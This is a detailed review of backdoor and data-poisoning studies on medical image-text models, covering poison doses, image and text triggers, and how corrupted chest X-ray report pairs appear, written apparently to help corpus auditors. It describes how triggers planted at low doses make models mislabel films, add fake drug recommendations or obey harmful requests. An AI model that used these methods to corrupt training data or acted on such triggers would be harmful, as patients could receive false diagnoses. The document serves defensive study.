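All three defences tested did poorly. Distorting the films at test time reduced attack success only from 99.8% to 98.1%. A detector trained to tell poisoned models from clean ones was right 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A method that masks suspicious parts of the image could guarantee only 8.5% accuracy and cut accuracy on clean films to 37%. These tests used the version of the attack that modifies training, so the results apply more to tampered model downloads than to poisoned corpora.

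Jin and colleagues also point out that ordinary X-rays already contain patches that look like triggers, and that medical labels are often wrong. If films with a certain mark also tended to have a certain wrong label, a model could learn a backdoor that nobody planned. They illustrate this with example images but don't measure how often it happens. The possibility is still a reason to compare the labels of films that share an unusual mark, even when nobody suspects an attack.

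### A dose somewhere between 0.05% and 20%

The MedCLIP study is easy to misquote because it gives the share of mismatched data as 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% for the frequency trigger in the results, and 5% in the conclusion. The listed settings are proportions of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and the algorithm uses the number as a probability, so 0.05 there means 5%. The figure in the abstract may come from reading 0.05 as a percentage.

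That list gives a poisoning rate of 5% for every frequency attack, 5% or 10% for the patch attacks on RSNA, and 20% for the patch attacks on COVIDx, which produced the 98% success rate. Jin and colleagues started their search at 5% and raised the rate until the attack worked, so they have no results for lower rates. In a corpus of 100,000 pairs, the abstract's figure would mean 50 poisoned pairs and the lowest listed rate would mean 5,000. If the list is right, the study did not test the lower figure and so can't justify looking for only 50 pairs.

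Another reason the proportions are hard to convert into a number of pairs is that the published algorithm selects films to poison afresh in every batch. One COVIDx patch run used 4,000 batches of 32 films, so the model would have processed about 25,600 triggered films out of 128,000, counting repeats. The shortest frequency run had 500 batches and about 800 triggered films. If the team's code follows the published algorithm, the trigger is added to different films each time, and there is no fixed set of poisoned pairs for an auditor to find. An attacker who plants pairs in a corpus before training can poison only a fixed set.

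### Eight images and a poisoned prompt

*BAPLe* (Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that needed far fewer altered images, only eight. It targets prompt learning, a way to adapt a model to a new task. A contrastive model can classify a slide by comparing it with a phrase for each possible answer, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the tissue type. The wording affects accuracy, so prompt learning replaces the fixed words with lists of numbers that are adjusted during training, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A few dozen images per class can be enough, which suits hospitals with little labelled data.

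Hanif and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker is an outside company that a hospital asks to tune a prompt for its task. The hospital sends the company some labelled images. The company adds a trigger and a false label to a few of them, then trains the prompt and a nearly invisible noise pattern together so that the prompt responds to the noise. The prompt it sends back works normally on clean images.

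The example with eight poisoned images used 288 images of colon tissue slides, 32 for each of nine tissue types. More than 90% of triggered test images got the attacker's label. Hanif and colleagues describe the eight images as a 5% poisoning rate, but eight out of 288 is 2.8%, and 5% would be about 14. When they varied the poisoning rate, the attack's success rate rose from 59% at a stated 1% (three images, if taken literally) to 72% at 2%, 95% at 3% and 99.9% at 5%. Even the lowest rate had a clear effect, since a model that ignored the trigger would give the attacker's label about 11% of the time with nine possible answers.

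On chest X-rays, the full attack succeeded 96.5% to 100% of the time across three test collections and two models, MedCLIP and BiomedCLIP. The comparison runs are more useful to someone checking a corpus, because in them Hanif and colleagues used an older attack that an attacker could attempt by altering data alone. It uses a fixed, visible patch and no learned noise. With prompt learning on COVIDx, this older attack succeeded 51% of the time against MedCLIP and 97.5% against BiomedCLIP.

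The 51% probably means that the attack failed. Hanif and colleagues ran each experiment with every class as the target and averaged the results. In a test with two answers, a model unaffected by the trigger averages exactly 50%, provided that every test image counts, because its shares for the two answers add up to 100%. The same kind of poisoned data therefore had no clear effect on one medical model but gave the attacker almost complete control over another. Success on COVIDx also dropped from 97.5% to 63% when they fine-tuned all of BiomedCLIP instead of only the prompt. Even if an attack fails on one model, a hospital can't assume that its own similar model is safe.

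This study and the MedCLIP study both use "BA" for "backdoor accuracy", but they measure different things. Jin and colleagues use it for accuracy on clean images, so a BA of 0.75 means the model still gets three quarters of them right. Hanif and colleagues use it for attack success, so the same value means the backdoor works three times out of four.

The figure of eight images also can't be used to plan for a large corpus, because those images made up nearly 3% of a tiny training set, the attacker designed the trigger during training, and the pretraining data stayed clean. Checking the hospital's 288 original images wouldn't reveal the poisoning, since only the company has the altered copies, so the hospital would have to test the prompt it got back.

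### A side marker that adds a drug recommendation

The attacks described so far change which label a model picks. In *BadToken*, Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) instead attacked models that write text, and included a small test with chest X-rays. Their trigger was the "L" that radiographers put on a film to mark the patient's left side. When it was present, the model wrote its usual description of the film and then added a sentence recommending a made-up medicine called "badtoken".

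In one experiment, researchers trained a general-purpose model on 2,000 chest X-rays with descriptions written by GPT-4. The attacker is the model's developer, who controls all of the training and can change every parameter. The training method uses each X-ray both with and without the trigger, so half of the training data was poisoned. This setup is very different from one in which an attacker hides a few corrupted pairs in a large corpus.

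The reported success rate of 98% comes from a test on 50 films, so the sentence appeared in 49 descriptions. It also appeared in one of the 50 descriptions of films without the trigger. The original model never produced it, with or without the trigger, a baseline missing from the MedCLIP study. With only 50 films, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 89% to almost 100% for attack success, and from almost zero to about 11% for false activations on clean films. The test is therefore too small to distinguish a backdoor that fires on one clean film in ten, which a busy hospital would soon notice, from one that fires on one in a thousand, which it might not.

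Real films often already have side markers, so this backdoor might activate without anyone altering an image. That could make it more dangerous but also easier to discover. Yuan and colleagues attribute the single false activation to the difficulty of distinguishing the marker from an X-ray background. They don't report how many of their clean films already had side markers.

The researchers' larger experiments, on everyday photographs, suggest how much the attack depended on controlling the training. The full method added an unwanted sentence to 100% of triggered captions, compared with 56% for a conventional attack that poisoned 10% of the same training set. Leaving the image network unchanged during training cut the full method's success to 48%. Developers often leave it unchanged, as in the tests for *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of general models with at most 5% of the fine-tuning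 data poisoned.

With 500 training photographs instead of 2,000, the trigger made almost no difference, since the sentence appeared in 68% of triggered captions and 65% of clean ones. Further training on 500 clean examples completely removed the backdoor that added a sentence. A second type, which replaced one word with another (such as "dog" with "cat"), still worked 98% of the time after the same training. Swapping "left" for "right" in a radiology report would be more worrying than adding a sentence, but the X-ray test only covered added sentences.

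### Thousands of altered captions and little visible damage

The experiment closest to a poisoned pretraining corpus used no trigger. Han, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Light-weight Fine-tuning Method for Defending Adversarial Noise...*, used the 59,958 training pairs in ROCOv2, a collection of radiology images and captions from journal articles. They altered 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the pairs (about 3,000 to 18,000) and continued training a general CLIP model on the resulting dataset.

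In one study, researchers altered either the images or the captions. The changes to the images were too faint to see and made the model represent an image as if it were an unrelated one. A language model altered the captions by changing up to five words, such as those giving the body part or whether a finding was present. For example, it changed a caption about three nodules that suggested a particular disease to one about two nodules that did not.

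The team then kept each model's image and text representations fixed and trained simple classifiers on them, using separate medical data. They trained the X-ray classifiers on ChestX-ray14 and tested them on that collection and on CheXpert. They trained the classifiers that answer questions about medical images on SLAKE and tested them on SLAKE and VQA-RAD.

| Pairs altered | ChestX-ray14 | CheXpert | SLAKE | VQA-RAD |
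|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3% | 82.2% | 82.3% | 71.2% |
| 5% of captions | 81.3% | 81.9% | 82.9% | 71.0% |
| 30% of captions | 78.9% | 79.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
| 5% of images | 81.5% | 81.3% | 83.1% | 70.9% |
| 30% of images | 78.2% | 77.8% | 79.8% | 67.5% |

With 3,000 altered captions, accuracy rose slightly on two tests and fell slightly on the other two. Han and colleagues suggest that a little noise keeps the model from fitting its training data too closely. They report a single figure for each setting with no measure of spread, so a difference of one point could also be chance. Even with nearly a third of the captions altered, the largest loss was 2.4 points. A corpus owner who looked only at benchmark scores would have no reason to suspect thousands of false captions.

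A new classifier trained on correct labels can compensate for faults in the representations, which may hide some of the damage. Han and colleagues therefore also had the models classify X-rays directly, by comparing each one with phrases such as "atelectasis" and "no atelectasis". The result was similar. On ChestX-ray14, accuracy was 72.4% with no altered captions, 72.8% with 5% altered and 71.2% with 30% altered.

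At every dose, accuracy on ChestX-ray14 was 0.5 to 0.7 points lower with random noise added to the caption input than with deliberately false captions. The false captions seem to have caused general damage rather than a backdoor. They contradicted their images in many different ways, so the model had no single false rule to learn. Han and colleagues did not test captions that all changed the same finding from present to absent. If all 3,000 had done so, the effect on that finding might have been much larger, and an average over 14 labels could have hidden it.

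One proposed repair for models already trained on altered pairs adds a small network on top of the fixed representations. The network is trained to reduce overlap between features, stay close to what the model had learned, and separate the diagnoses more clearly. With 20% of the images altered, accuracy on ChestX-ray14 was 81.8% with this repair and 80.2% with a similar network trained without these extra goals.

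Most of that gain had little to do with the altered images. The same repair raised accuracy from 81.2% to 82.5% on a model trained on the unaltered corpus, so 1.3 of the 1.6 points came from a better classifier. The repair may still be worth using, but the gain is weak evidence that corrupted pretraining can be undone. The repair also leaves the false pairs in the corpus, where they will affect the next model trained on it, and the study did not test it on a backdoor.

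### Where the figure of 100 to 500 samples comes from

Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health care AI systems, usually with at least 60% success, regardless of dataset size. For medical image-text models, at least, the figure is an extrapolation rather than a measurement.

Their summary of the evidence has six rows: three on language models, two on image classifiers and one on software agents that learn from rewards. None covers a model that learns from images and text together. The table lists clinical uses for each kind of model, but the study conditions are mostly general benchmarks. The first language-model row, for example, lists "clinical documentation and diagnosis" as the application and standard language datasets as the test conditions. The row with the widest range, 100 to 500 images with 70% to 95% success, does include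 some medical imaging datasets, but its results are for classifiers that take only images.

Abtahi and colleagues cite five works for the main figure, and none has a medical subject in its title. One is the study by Souly and colleagues, which used text models. Two others are about language models that learn from instructions or human ratings, and the last two, from 2018 and 2019, are about backdoors in neural networks generally. The review is not independent support for a count of around 250, because that number came from the Souly study, which is part of the review's evidence.

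It also suggests why the count matters more than the percentage. Training usually goes through the data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give the model 750 to 1,250 chances to learn the backdoor, however many clean samples surround them. This arithmetic doesn't show that 750 chances are enough for a given medical model. The shortest MedCLIP run, with about 800 triggered films, falls within that range, and its attack succeeded 91% of the time. But those films made up 5% of the training data, so the run can't separate the effect of their number from that of their share.

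Abtahi and colleagues state that they ran no attacks of their own and that feasibility may vary with local conditions. Their example of 250 poisoned images in a million-image radiology dataset is hypothetical. It is reasonable to plan for an attack of that size, since the general experiments make it plausible, but not to cite the example as something that happened to a medical image-text model.

### What the medical experiments leave open

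These experiments show that medical image-text models can learn backdoors and still have high clean accuracy. Mislabelling 5% to 20% of the training data, without changing the training method, was probably enough to backdoor MedCLIP, and adding a fixed patch to a few percent of the images was enough for BiomedCLIP. Results varied widely between models, triggers and test sets, so no single success rate describes medical models in general.

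None of these experiments trained a model in the normal way on a large medical corpus containing a small, fixed number of poisoned pairs. None varied the number of poisoned pairs separately from the number of clean ones, as Souly and colleagues did for text. The test with written X-ray descriptions gave the attacker full control of training, so it doesn't show whether false sentences in a few hundred real reports would teach a report-writing model to repeat them. No one tried to change the result for one chosen patient's film, though Carlini and Terzis needed only three poisoned pairs to do this for a chosen photograph.

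More recent medical work does not necessarily fill these gaps. For instance, *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies retrieval poisoning, which leaves the training data clean. One of its examples is still useful to anyone who reads reports. A normal chest X-ray report is changed to describe mild abnormalities in several places at once, with a slightly enlarged heart and faint shadows at the base of the lungs, and nothing in the wording looks out of place.

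Researchers in the medical studies mostly chose doses that would work instead of looking for the smallest effective dose. Their high doses are therefore no reason to relax the planning targets from general models, which remain the best available until someone runs experiments to find that minimum.

| Experiment | What the attacker controls | Altered examples | Result | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
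| Jin and colleagues, mislabelled data alone | Images and labels used in fine-tuning | 5% to 20%, by the listed settings | 91% to 100% success, but 34% to 51% for the patch on RSNA | No unpoisoned baseline and no dose below 5% |
| Jin and colleagues, modified training | Data and training code | The same shares | 99% to 100% success, but 47% to 63% for the patch on RSNA | Fits a tampered model better than a poisoned corpus |
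| Hanif and colleagues, learned noise | Data, trigger design and prompt training | 8 of 288 images | Over 90% success | Pretraining data stayed clean |
| Hanif and colleagues, fixed patch | Data alone would be enough | A stated 5% of a small set | On COVIDx with prompt learning, 51% for MedCLIP and 97.5% for BiomedCLIP | No large corpus |
| Yuan and colleagues, X-ray test | All of the training | 2,000 films, each with and without the trigger | 49 of 50 triggered films and 1 of 50 clean ones | Only 50 test films and no small doses |
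| Han and colleagues | Images or captions used in pretraining | About 3,000 to 18,000 of 59,958 pairs | Accuracy between 1.2 points higher and 4.4 points lower | No trigger and no chosen output |

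## What corruption looks like in the text, the image and the match

Checking only the films in a corpus would miss a lot of corruption. In most of the medical experiments the trigger was a mark on the image, but a pair is also corrupted when a film is filed with another patient's report. In that case the film itself is fine, so inspecting it won't reveal the error.

### Four kinds of corrupted pair

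Each example below is a chest X-ray with its report. The last three columns show what a careful reader would notice from the image alone, the text alone, and both together.

| What is wrong | Example | Image only | Text only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image, true text | A conversion script flips a film left to right. The report correctly describes fluid around the left lung. | The heart points the wrong way | Nothing | The fluid is on the wrong side as well |
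| True image, altered text | The film shows fluid around the left lung. Someone changes "moderate left effusion" to "no effusion". | Nothing | Nothing, unless another sentence still mentions the fluid | The film shows fluid that the report denies |
| True image and true text, wrongly matched | A film showing a pacemaker has the report of a patient with clear lungs and no pacemaker. | Nothing | Nothing | The report doesn't mention the pacemaker |
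| Plausible pair with a repeated mark or phrase | 75 films with faint, debatable shadows have a small bright dot in one corner. Each report calls the lungs clear. | A dot that looks like an ordinary blemish | An ordinary normal report | A defensible report on a borderline film |

The dot is the hardest to catch because each pair is acceptable on its own, even when read carefully. A reader would have to collect the films with the dot, compare their reports with those of similar films without it, and notice that the dot always comes with the same conclusion. A mark can also be something that belongs on a film, like the "L" side marker that Yuan and colleagues used as a trigger in their test.

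Even a reader with both the image and the report will miss some errors. If the reports of two patients with clear chests are swapped, nobody can tell from the images, though the swap also teaches the model little that is false. A report that doesn't mention an enlarged heart is harder to judge. Agudelo-Londoño and colleagues found hundreds of such reports that were probably ordinary omissions, so a reader who finds one can't tell whether the radiologist left out the finding or somebody deleted the sentence.

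### Real captions on the wrong images

The experiment closest to a filing error mismatched images and texts without altering either. Earlier research on poisoning models like CLIP had concentrated on the image side. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2023) tested whether an attacker could also corrupt searches that start from text. They fine-tuned an existing CLIP model on roughly 156,000 pairs of everyday photographs and captions. In 125 of those pairs (0.08%), a photograph of an aeroplane had a caption about sheep.

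The team then searched a separate set of photographs using new captions about sheep. For 93.6% of these captions, an aeroplane appeared in the first ten results, compared with 20% for randomly chosen captions. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before, returning the right image in the first ten results 96.8% of the time, down from 97.1%. The effect was weaker on a second collection, COCO, despite more poisoning. With 1,420 mismatched pairs (0.24%), captions about boats returned a dog in the first ten results 51.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for random captions. A dog was no more likely than before to be the first result.

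The same study found that either half of the model could learn the false link alone. The success rate on the sheep captions was 92.0% when the team trained only the image half and 91.2% when they trained only the text half. A hospital that keeps a trusted image network fixed and trains only the text half is therefore not protected, and testing the image network alone could miss the damage.

All 125 mismatches went in the same direction, from sheep to aeroplanes, whereas accidental filing errors usually vary. Someone who finds ten mismatched pairs in a sample should check whether they all go in the same direction. Ten pneumonia films with normal reports are more worrying than ten unrelated swaps, even though the error rate is the same.

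Correct pairs can also weaken the effect of corrupted ones. Yang, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with every combination of 20 subjects, and the poisoning worked least well when the target images showed people. Many photographs labeled as other subjects, such as chairs or televisions, also had people in them, so the training data contained far more correct examples of people than the labels suggested.

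### Altered text that reads well

A newly written caption can do more damage than a borrowed one. Yao and colleagues paired each of 24 photographs with 35 new captions that described the wrong subject, in a training set of a million pairs from Conceptual Captions. The model misread 23 of the 24, for a reported success rate of 95.83%. With a million pairs from YFCC, it misread 22. The method of Yang, He and colleagues, which reuses existing captions, caused 15 misreadings on Conceptual Captions and 16 on YFCC. If all 24 photographs were in the same training run, the poisoned pairs numbered 840, or 0.084% of the data. That is far more than the three pairs Carlini and Terzis used, but the success rate was much higher.

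Yao and colleagues chose and rewrote captions so that the incidental details also suited the wrong subject. The altered captions had an average perplexity of 409, compared with 755 for the original web captions, which means that the false ones were more predictable to a language model. Someone checking the text for clumsy or garbled sentences would have flagged the genuine captions first, so good writing is not evidence that a caption is true. The gap might be smaller for radiology reports, which are more uniform than web captions.

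In medicine, the most convincing edits are small. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives an example, although it did not alter any training data. One original report describes a broken catheter near the collarbone and a heart of normal size. The altered version keeps the catheter, which is the detail a reader would remember, but changes the heart finding to "mild cardiomegaly", a slightly enlarged heart. A reader would notice a skull fracture in a chest report, but this edit is hard to spot because thousands of genuine reports mention a slightly enlarged heart.

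Two doctoral students in medicine tried to find such edits among 200 medical texts. When two of the 200 were altered, their average F1 score was 0.087, which is what a reader would get by flagging 21 texts and catching one of the two. With 20 altered texts, the score rose to 0.49, partly because there were more to find. The test had only two readers, who judged the text without the images. With the images, they could at least have checked the size of the heart.

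Language models have had similar trouble reading text. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* had models choose between genuine clinical guidelines and altered ones. In 5,332 evaluations where the alteration affected safety, such as a deleted allergy warning or a wrong dose, the models picked the harmful version 56% of the time. GPT-4.1 recognised 92.5% of fabricated citations and 98% of outdated versions, but it did no better than other models when the meaning had changed. GPT-4.1 is now old, and choosing a guideline to follow is a different task from auditing a corpus. Still, a check that does well on false references may do badly on false findings, so it needs testing on both.

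### Phrases that act as triggers

In their backdoor experiments, Yao and colleagues added a polite sentence asking for high-quality results to captions on various subjects and paired them with photographs of boats. In a model trained on these pairs, adding the sentence to an unrelated search made a boat the top result 98.68% of the time, compared with 0.38% in a model trained on clean data. Using a rare, meaningless word instead of the sentence worked 92.66% of the time. On YFCC, the sentence worked 79.1% of the time and the word 70.6%.

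The version with the rare word used only 100 poisoned pairs in a million, made from 20 boat photographs with five captions each. Yao and colleagues also found that 50 to 75 poisoned samples were enough to put a boat among the first five results more than 80% of the time. Reaching the first five is easier than ranking first, but the result suggests that the planning target of 75 pairs, which comes from image triggers, is not too strict for text.

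Text triggers are also more likely than image triggers to survive processing. Websites and preparation scripts crop, compress and shrink images, which can erase a small mark, but they usually copy text unchanged. Even de-identification would leave an ordinary-looking sentence alone.

*BackdoorVLM* offers the broadest comparison for models that answer questions about images. It fine-tuned two general models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 clean examples plus 200 poisoned ones, a rate of about 1%. The poisoned examples were meant to teach five behaviours: refusing to answer, adding an unwanted sentence, obeying harmful requests, calling a car a banana, and describing the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed. When the user's question contained a trigger word or sentence, four of the behaviours appeared at least 97% of the time in both models, but calling a car a banana succeeded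 only 18% to 78% of the time.

Image triggers depended much more on the dose and the size of the mark. The table shows two of the behaviours for one model, LLaVA-1.5.

| Trigger | Adds a sentence, about 1% poisoned | Adds a sentence, about 5% | Calls a car a banana, about 1% | Calls a car a banana, about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word in the question | 100% | Not tested | 73% | Not tested |
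| Small patch of noise | 0% | 98% | 17% | 72% |
| Wave pattern over the whole image | 0% | 100% | 25% | 68% |
| Second picture blended over the whole image | 94% | 97% | 70% | 78% |

At 1% poisoning, the small patch barely had an effect. LLaVA-1.5 called a car a banana 17% of the time with the patch and 11% of the time without any trigger. At 5%, or 1,000 poisoned examples, the same patch worked well. The blended picture already had a strong effect on LLaVA-1.5 at 1%, but its success rate for the added sentence was only 30% in Qwen2.5-VL. The 5% tests with all three image triggers covered only LLaVA-1.5.

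When the poisoned examples contained a trigger word and a patch together, the models mostly learned to respond to the word. In LLaVA-1.5, the word alone produced the added sentence 99.3% of the time, and the patch alone never did. An investigator who notices an odd patch on a group of films might therefore add it to clean films, see no change in the model's answers, and wrongly conclude that the patch is harmless. The test also has to include any unusual wording that came with those films.

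Swapping one concept for another was the hardest behaviour to teach with words, which is mildly reassuring because it is the behaviour closest to a false medical finding. But cars and bananas are very different, and this benchmark doesn't show whether "effusion" and "no effusion", or "left" and "right", would be easier to swap.

A phrase can only act as a trigger if the model receives it as input. A contrastive model takes the report text as input, so a trigger could appear anywhere in a report. A question-answering model receives the question, and some report-writing models receive the referring doctor's note. If a report-writing model receives only the image, a strange phrase in its training reports can't act as a trigger, though the model may learn to repeat it. Checks of question-answering corpora should therefore cover the questions as carefully as the answers.

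### False medical text without images

Studies of text-only models show that false medical statements in training data can cause harm without any trigger. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues put AI-written misinformation into the Pile, a large public collection of training text. NYU Langone, where the team works, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. According to TechSpot, the false material covered three fields, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

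Two accounts of the study report the harm at that dose differently. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions, while Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* reports that over 7% of answers were harmful. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the first is an increase and the second is a share of all answers. The poisoned models scored about the same as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, similar to what Han and colleagues found with models trained on altered captions.

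Even this small percentage amounts to a lot of text. Kowatek quotes the team's estimate that a similar attack on Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That works out at about 500 tokens per article, and it is 160 times the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a simple backdoor. The team projected the estimate from the percentage rather than testing it on Llama 2, and it can't be converted into a number of image-text pairs.

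Alber and colleagues also built a way to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between diseases, drugs and treatments. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that it caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and that 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This kind of check can catch a false claim about a drug, but the graph doesn't record whether a particular patient has fluid around the left lung, so a person or a model still has to check radiology reports against the images.

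### False reasoning, and why rare diseases may be more exposed

A false explanation may do more harm than a false answer. In *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used questions from Chinese medical exams to try to make a 4-billion-parameter language model worse at one subject, fever. Their test set had 183 questions that mentioned fever and more than 3,000 that didn't.

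Researchers first trained a model on 125 fever questions with either wrong answers or altered medical terms, but no explanations, mixed with 2,000 correct questions on other subjects. Accuracy on fever stayed at 79.8% with the wrong answers and rose slightly with the altered terms. They then trained on 125 false examples that each included a short argument for the wrong answer, mixed with 1,300 correct examples on other subjects. Accuracy on fever fell to 71.6%, which is about 15 more wrong answers out of 183, and accuracy on other subjects fell from 82.1% to 78.9%. Training on the 1,300 correct examples alone had lowered the fever score by less than a percentage point, so the false arguments probably caused most of the drop.

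The runs also differed in their share of false examples, which was 5.9% in the runs without explanations and 8.8% in the run with them, and that share mattered. When Xie and colleagues kept the 125 false arguments but doubled the correct examples to 2,600, fever accuracy was 78.7%, almost back to normal. It dropped again, to 72.7%, when they doubled the false arguments too. Bare wrong answers could therefore have seemed harmless partly because they were more diluted. In the backdoor experiments, by contrast, adding clean data made little difference. A backdoor trains the model to respond to something new, whereas these examples had to compete with what the model had already learned about fever and with everything else in the training set.

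The abstract states that the attack works only if the training data contain no correct examples of the same subject. The detailed results are less tidy. The team replaced some of the 1,300 correct examples with correct ones about fever and kept the 125 false ones:

| Correct fever examples in training | Accuracy on fever questions |
|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 79.8% |
| 0 | 71.6% |
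| 50 | 70.5% |
| 100 | 72.7% |
| 200 | 73.8% |
| 400 | 75.4% |

Correct examples reduced the harm but did not remove it, even when they outnumbered the false ones by more than three to one. With only 183 questions, differences of two or three points between rows could be due to chance, though the overall direction is fairly clear.

Fever is a common subject, appearing in 6.4% of the training questions, and Xie and colleagues had to leave out the correct ones to get the full effect. With a rare disease, an attacker might not have to leave anything out. In a hypothetical corpus of 100,000 chest X-ray pairs, with 5,000 cases of pneumonia and 12 of a rare lung disease, 20 false pneumonia reports would be 0.4% of the reports on pneumonia, while 20 false reports about the rare disease would outnumber the true ones. The model's average accuracy would hardly change, whatever it learned from the false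 reports about the rare disease.

This is an inference, since the study tested neither rare diseases nor images, and one of its results suggests the opposite. A smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters and much weaker medical knowledge, lost no accuracy on fever even with 500 false examples. A model that knows little about a rare disease may also have little accuracy to lose, but it would have few correct examples to learn from, and a corpus is often assembled to teach it about such diseases. When only a few dozen pairs mention a rare diagnosis, checking them all is a quick precaution. In question-and-answer corpora, the reviewer should read the explanation as well as the final answer.

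### When no reader can see the change

Manual review has a serious weakness, because some image changes are invisible to people. The frequency trigger of Jin and colleagues was nearly invisible. The retrieval study altered its images as well as its reports, changing no pixel by more than 16 of 255 brightness levels. It describes the altered images as clinically indistinguishable from the originals, but it tested its two student readers only on texts.

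A poisoned pair with an invisible trigger is easier to find when its text is false. If an attacker adds the trigger to a pneumonia film and attaches a report of normal findings, a reader won't see the trigger but can see the pneumonia and notice that the report contradicts it.

Corruption is harder to spot when the image and text appear to agree. An attacker can change a normal film very slightly so that the model represents it as if it showed pneumonia, and leave the accurate report in place. The model then learns to associate pneumonia-like features with the words "clear lungs". A radiologist who checks the film against the report will approve the pair, as will anyone who checks only one of them.

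*BackdoorVLM* tested Shadowcast, an attack of this type, with 200 altered photographs, and it failed completely on both models. The paper notes that Shadowcast was designed for concepts that resemble each other, but the test used cars and bananas. X-rays of pneumonia and of a normal chest are much more alike, so the failure is weak evidence that X-rays are safe from the attack. To detect changes like these, a corpus owner needs a computer to measure the images or compare them with the hospital's original files, because additional human readers would approve the same pairs again.

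## How hospitals' records differ and why one threshold fails

A computer can flag an image-report pair as unusual only by comparing it with what is usual, which varies between hospitals. At one hospital, a one-line report may mean that someone deleted text, while at another it is how the radiologists normally write.

### How reports differ

Guided by a radiologist, Jeong, Li and colleagues (2026) classified the ways chest X-ray reports can differ without changing the medical meaning in *Reporting Practice Matters*. Radiologists vary in layout, in how many normal findings they list, in how precisely they give locations and measurements, and in wording. For example, "no pneumothorax, no pleural effusion" can also be written as "pleural spaces are clear". When the team had a language model rewrite reports in these ways, radiologists found a difference that could affect treatment in only 6 of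 480 cases.

Some hospitals leave out whole sections of a report. Of the 187,711 reports in Stanford's collection, 187,575 have an impression (the radiologist's summary), but only 47,328 have a findings section (the detailed observations), according to *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024). A check for contradictions between the two sections can't run on the other three quarters. Boston's MIMIC-CXR reports have headings in capitals, but the hospital's software did not enforce the section names, according to *Diagnostic Captioning* (2021). Templates don't guarantee uniform reports either. *Multilingual RECIST classification of radiology reports using supervised learning* found reports that did not follow their hospital's template and had no conclusion.

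Repeated wording is common too. In PadChest, the Spanish collection from a hospital in Alicante, the 1,000 most frequent sentences make up 46% of all sentences (Bustos, Salinas et al., 2019). An identical sentence in thousands of reports is therefore normal there and is weak evidence that someone planted a trigger phrase.

*ReXamine-Global* (Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues, 2024) used 40 chest X-ray reports from each of six hospitals in six countries. Software had translated the German reports into English and left oddities such as "ateal" and "delineable", so a check for garbled text would flag many of them. The Taiwanese reports were full of abbreviations, such as "Rt" for "right" and "r/o" for "rule out". In one, "R/o bullae over right lung apex" probably means that the radiologist suspected bullae (air pockets), but a program that treats "rule out" as a denial would record them as absent.

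Radiologists also differ in how they express doubt. A label-extraction program marked pneumonia as uncertain 19,367 times in the Stanford reports, present 4,847 times and absent 3,322 times, according to *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026). Counting the uncertain cases as pneumonia would multiply the positive labels by five. German can express doubt within a single word, such as "Metastasensuspekt" ("suspicious for metastasis"), which a search for "Metastasen" would wrongly count as a definite finding.

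Many reports depend on an earlier scan. About 95% of the Stanford reports have a section that lists the scans used for comparison. In Alicante, radiologists following hospital patients often wrote that a finding had not changed, without naming it. Bustos and colleagues labelled such sentences "Unchanged" and advised users to copy the label from the patient's previous study or delete it, because a model can't learn the label from the film. For the same reason, a reviewer can't check the label against that film alone.

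Later corrections can look like tampering. Some Boston reports have an addendum as well as the main text, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). An addendum may contradict the main text because the radiologist was correcting a mistake, and a script that keeps only the main text would keep the mistake.

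Hospitals also differ in who writes and signs their reports. At a hospital in Kunming, China, junior radiologists draft the reports and senior ones review them (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, 2026). Two senior radiologists later reread 95,582 of those reports and still found errors in 4.6% of them that were visible from the text alone. The 126,556 head-scan reports in *Deep learning to automate the labelling of head MRI datasets* came from one London hospital trust, where 17 neuroradiologists wrote them in different styles. A sudden change in wording may therefore mean only that a new doctor has started. Outside users of MIMIC-CXR can't check this because Johnson and colleagues removed the electronic signatures.

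### How images differ

A small mark in the corner of a film is a classic trigger, but scanners routinely add such marks, and many write the patient's position or the time directly into the image. Johnson and colleagues used black boxes to cover text that might identify a patient and left other text visible. Some Boston films therefore have black boxes, while others carry notes such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit).

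When patients can't stand, staff often use a portable machine and take the chest X-ray from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is. About a third of the Boston images were taken this way. An image with a large heart shadow paired with a report of normal heart size may therefore look like a false pair but be correct.

The scanner's maker is a poor guide to where an X-ray came from. *ReXVQA* lists six makers in the data behind ReXGradient-160K, and each hospital system used several of them. Image size differs more clearly between collections, because ReXGradient-160K's images were shrunk while Bustos and colleagues kept their Alicante images at full size. In a merged corpus, a filter against low-resolution images could delete most of ReXGradient-160K and none of the Alicante images.

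| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert Plus | PadChest | ReXGradient-160K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | One Boston hospital | Stanford | One hospital in Alicante, Spain | 79 US sites |
| Studies | 227,835 | 187,711 | 109,931 | 160,000 |
| Language | English | English | Spanish | English |
| Report layout | Headings in capitals, with names that vary | Almost always an impression, findings in 25% | Always a description of the film, sometimes an impression | Four sections, extracted by GPT-4o |
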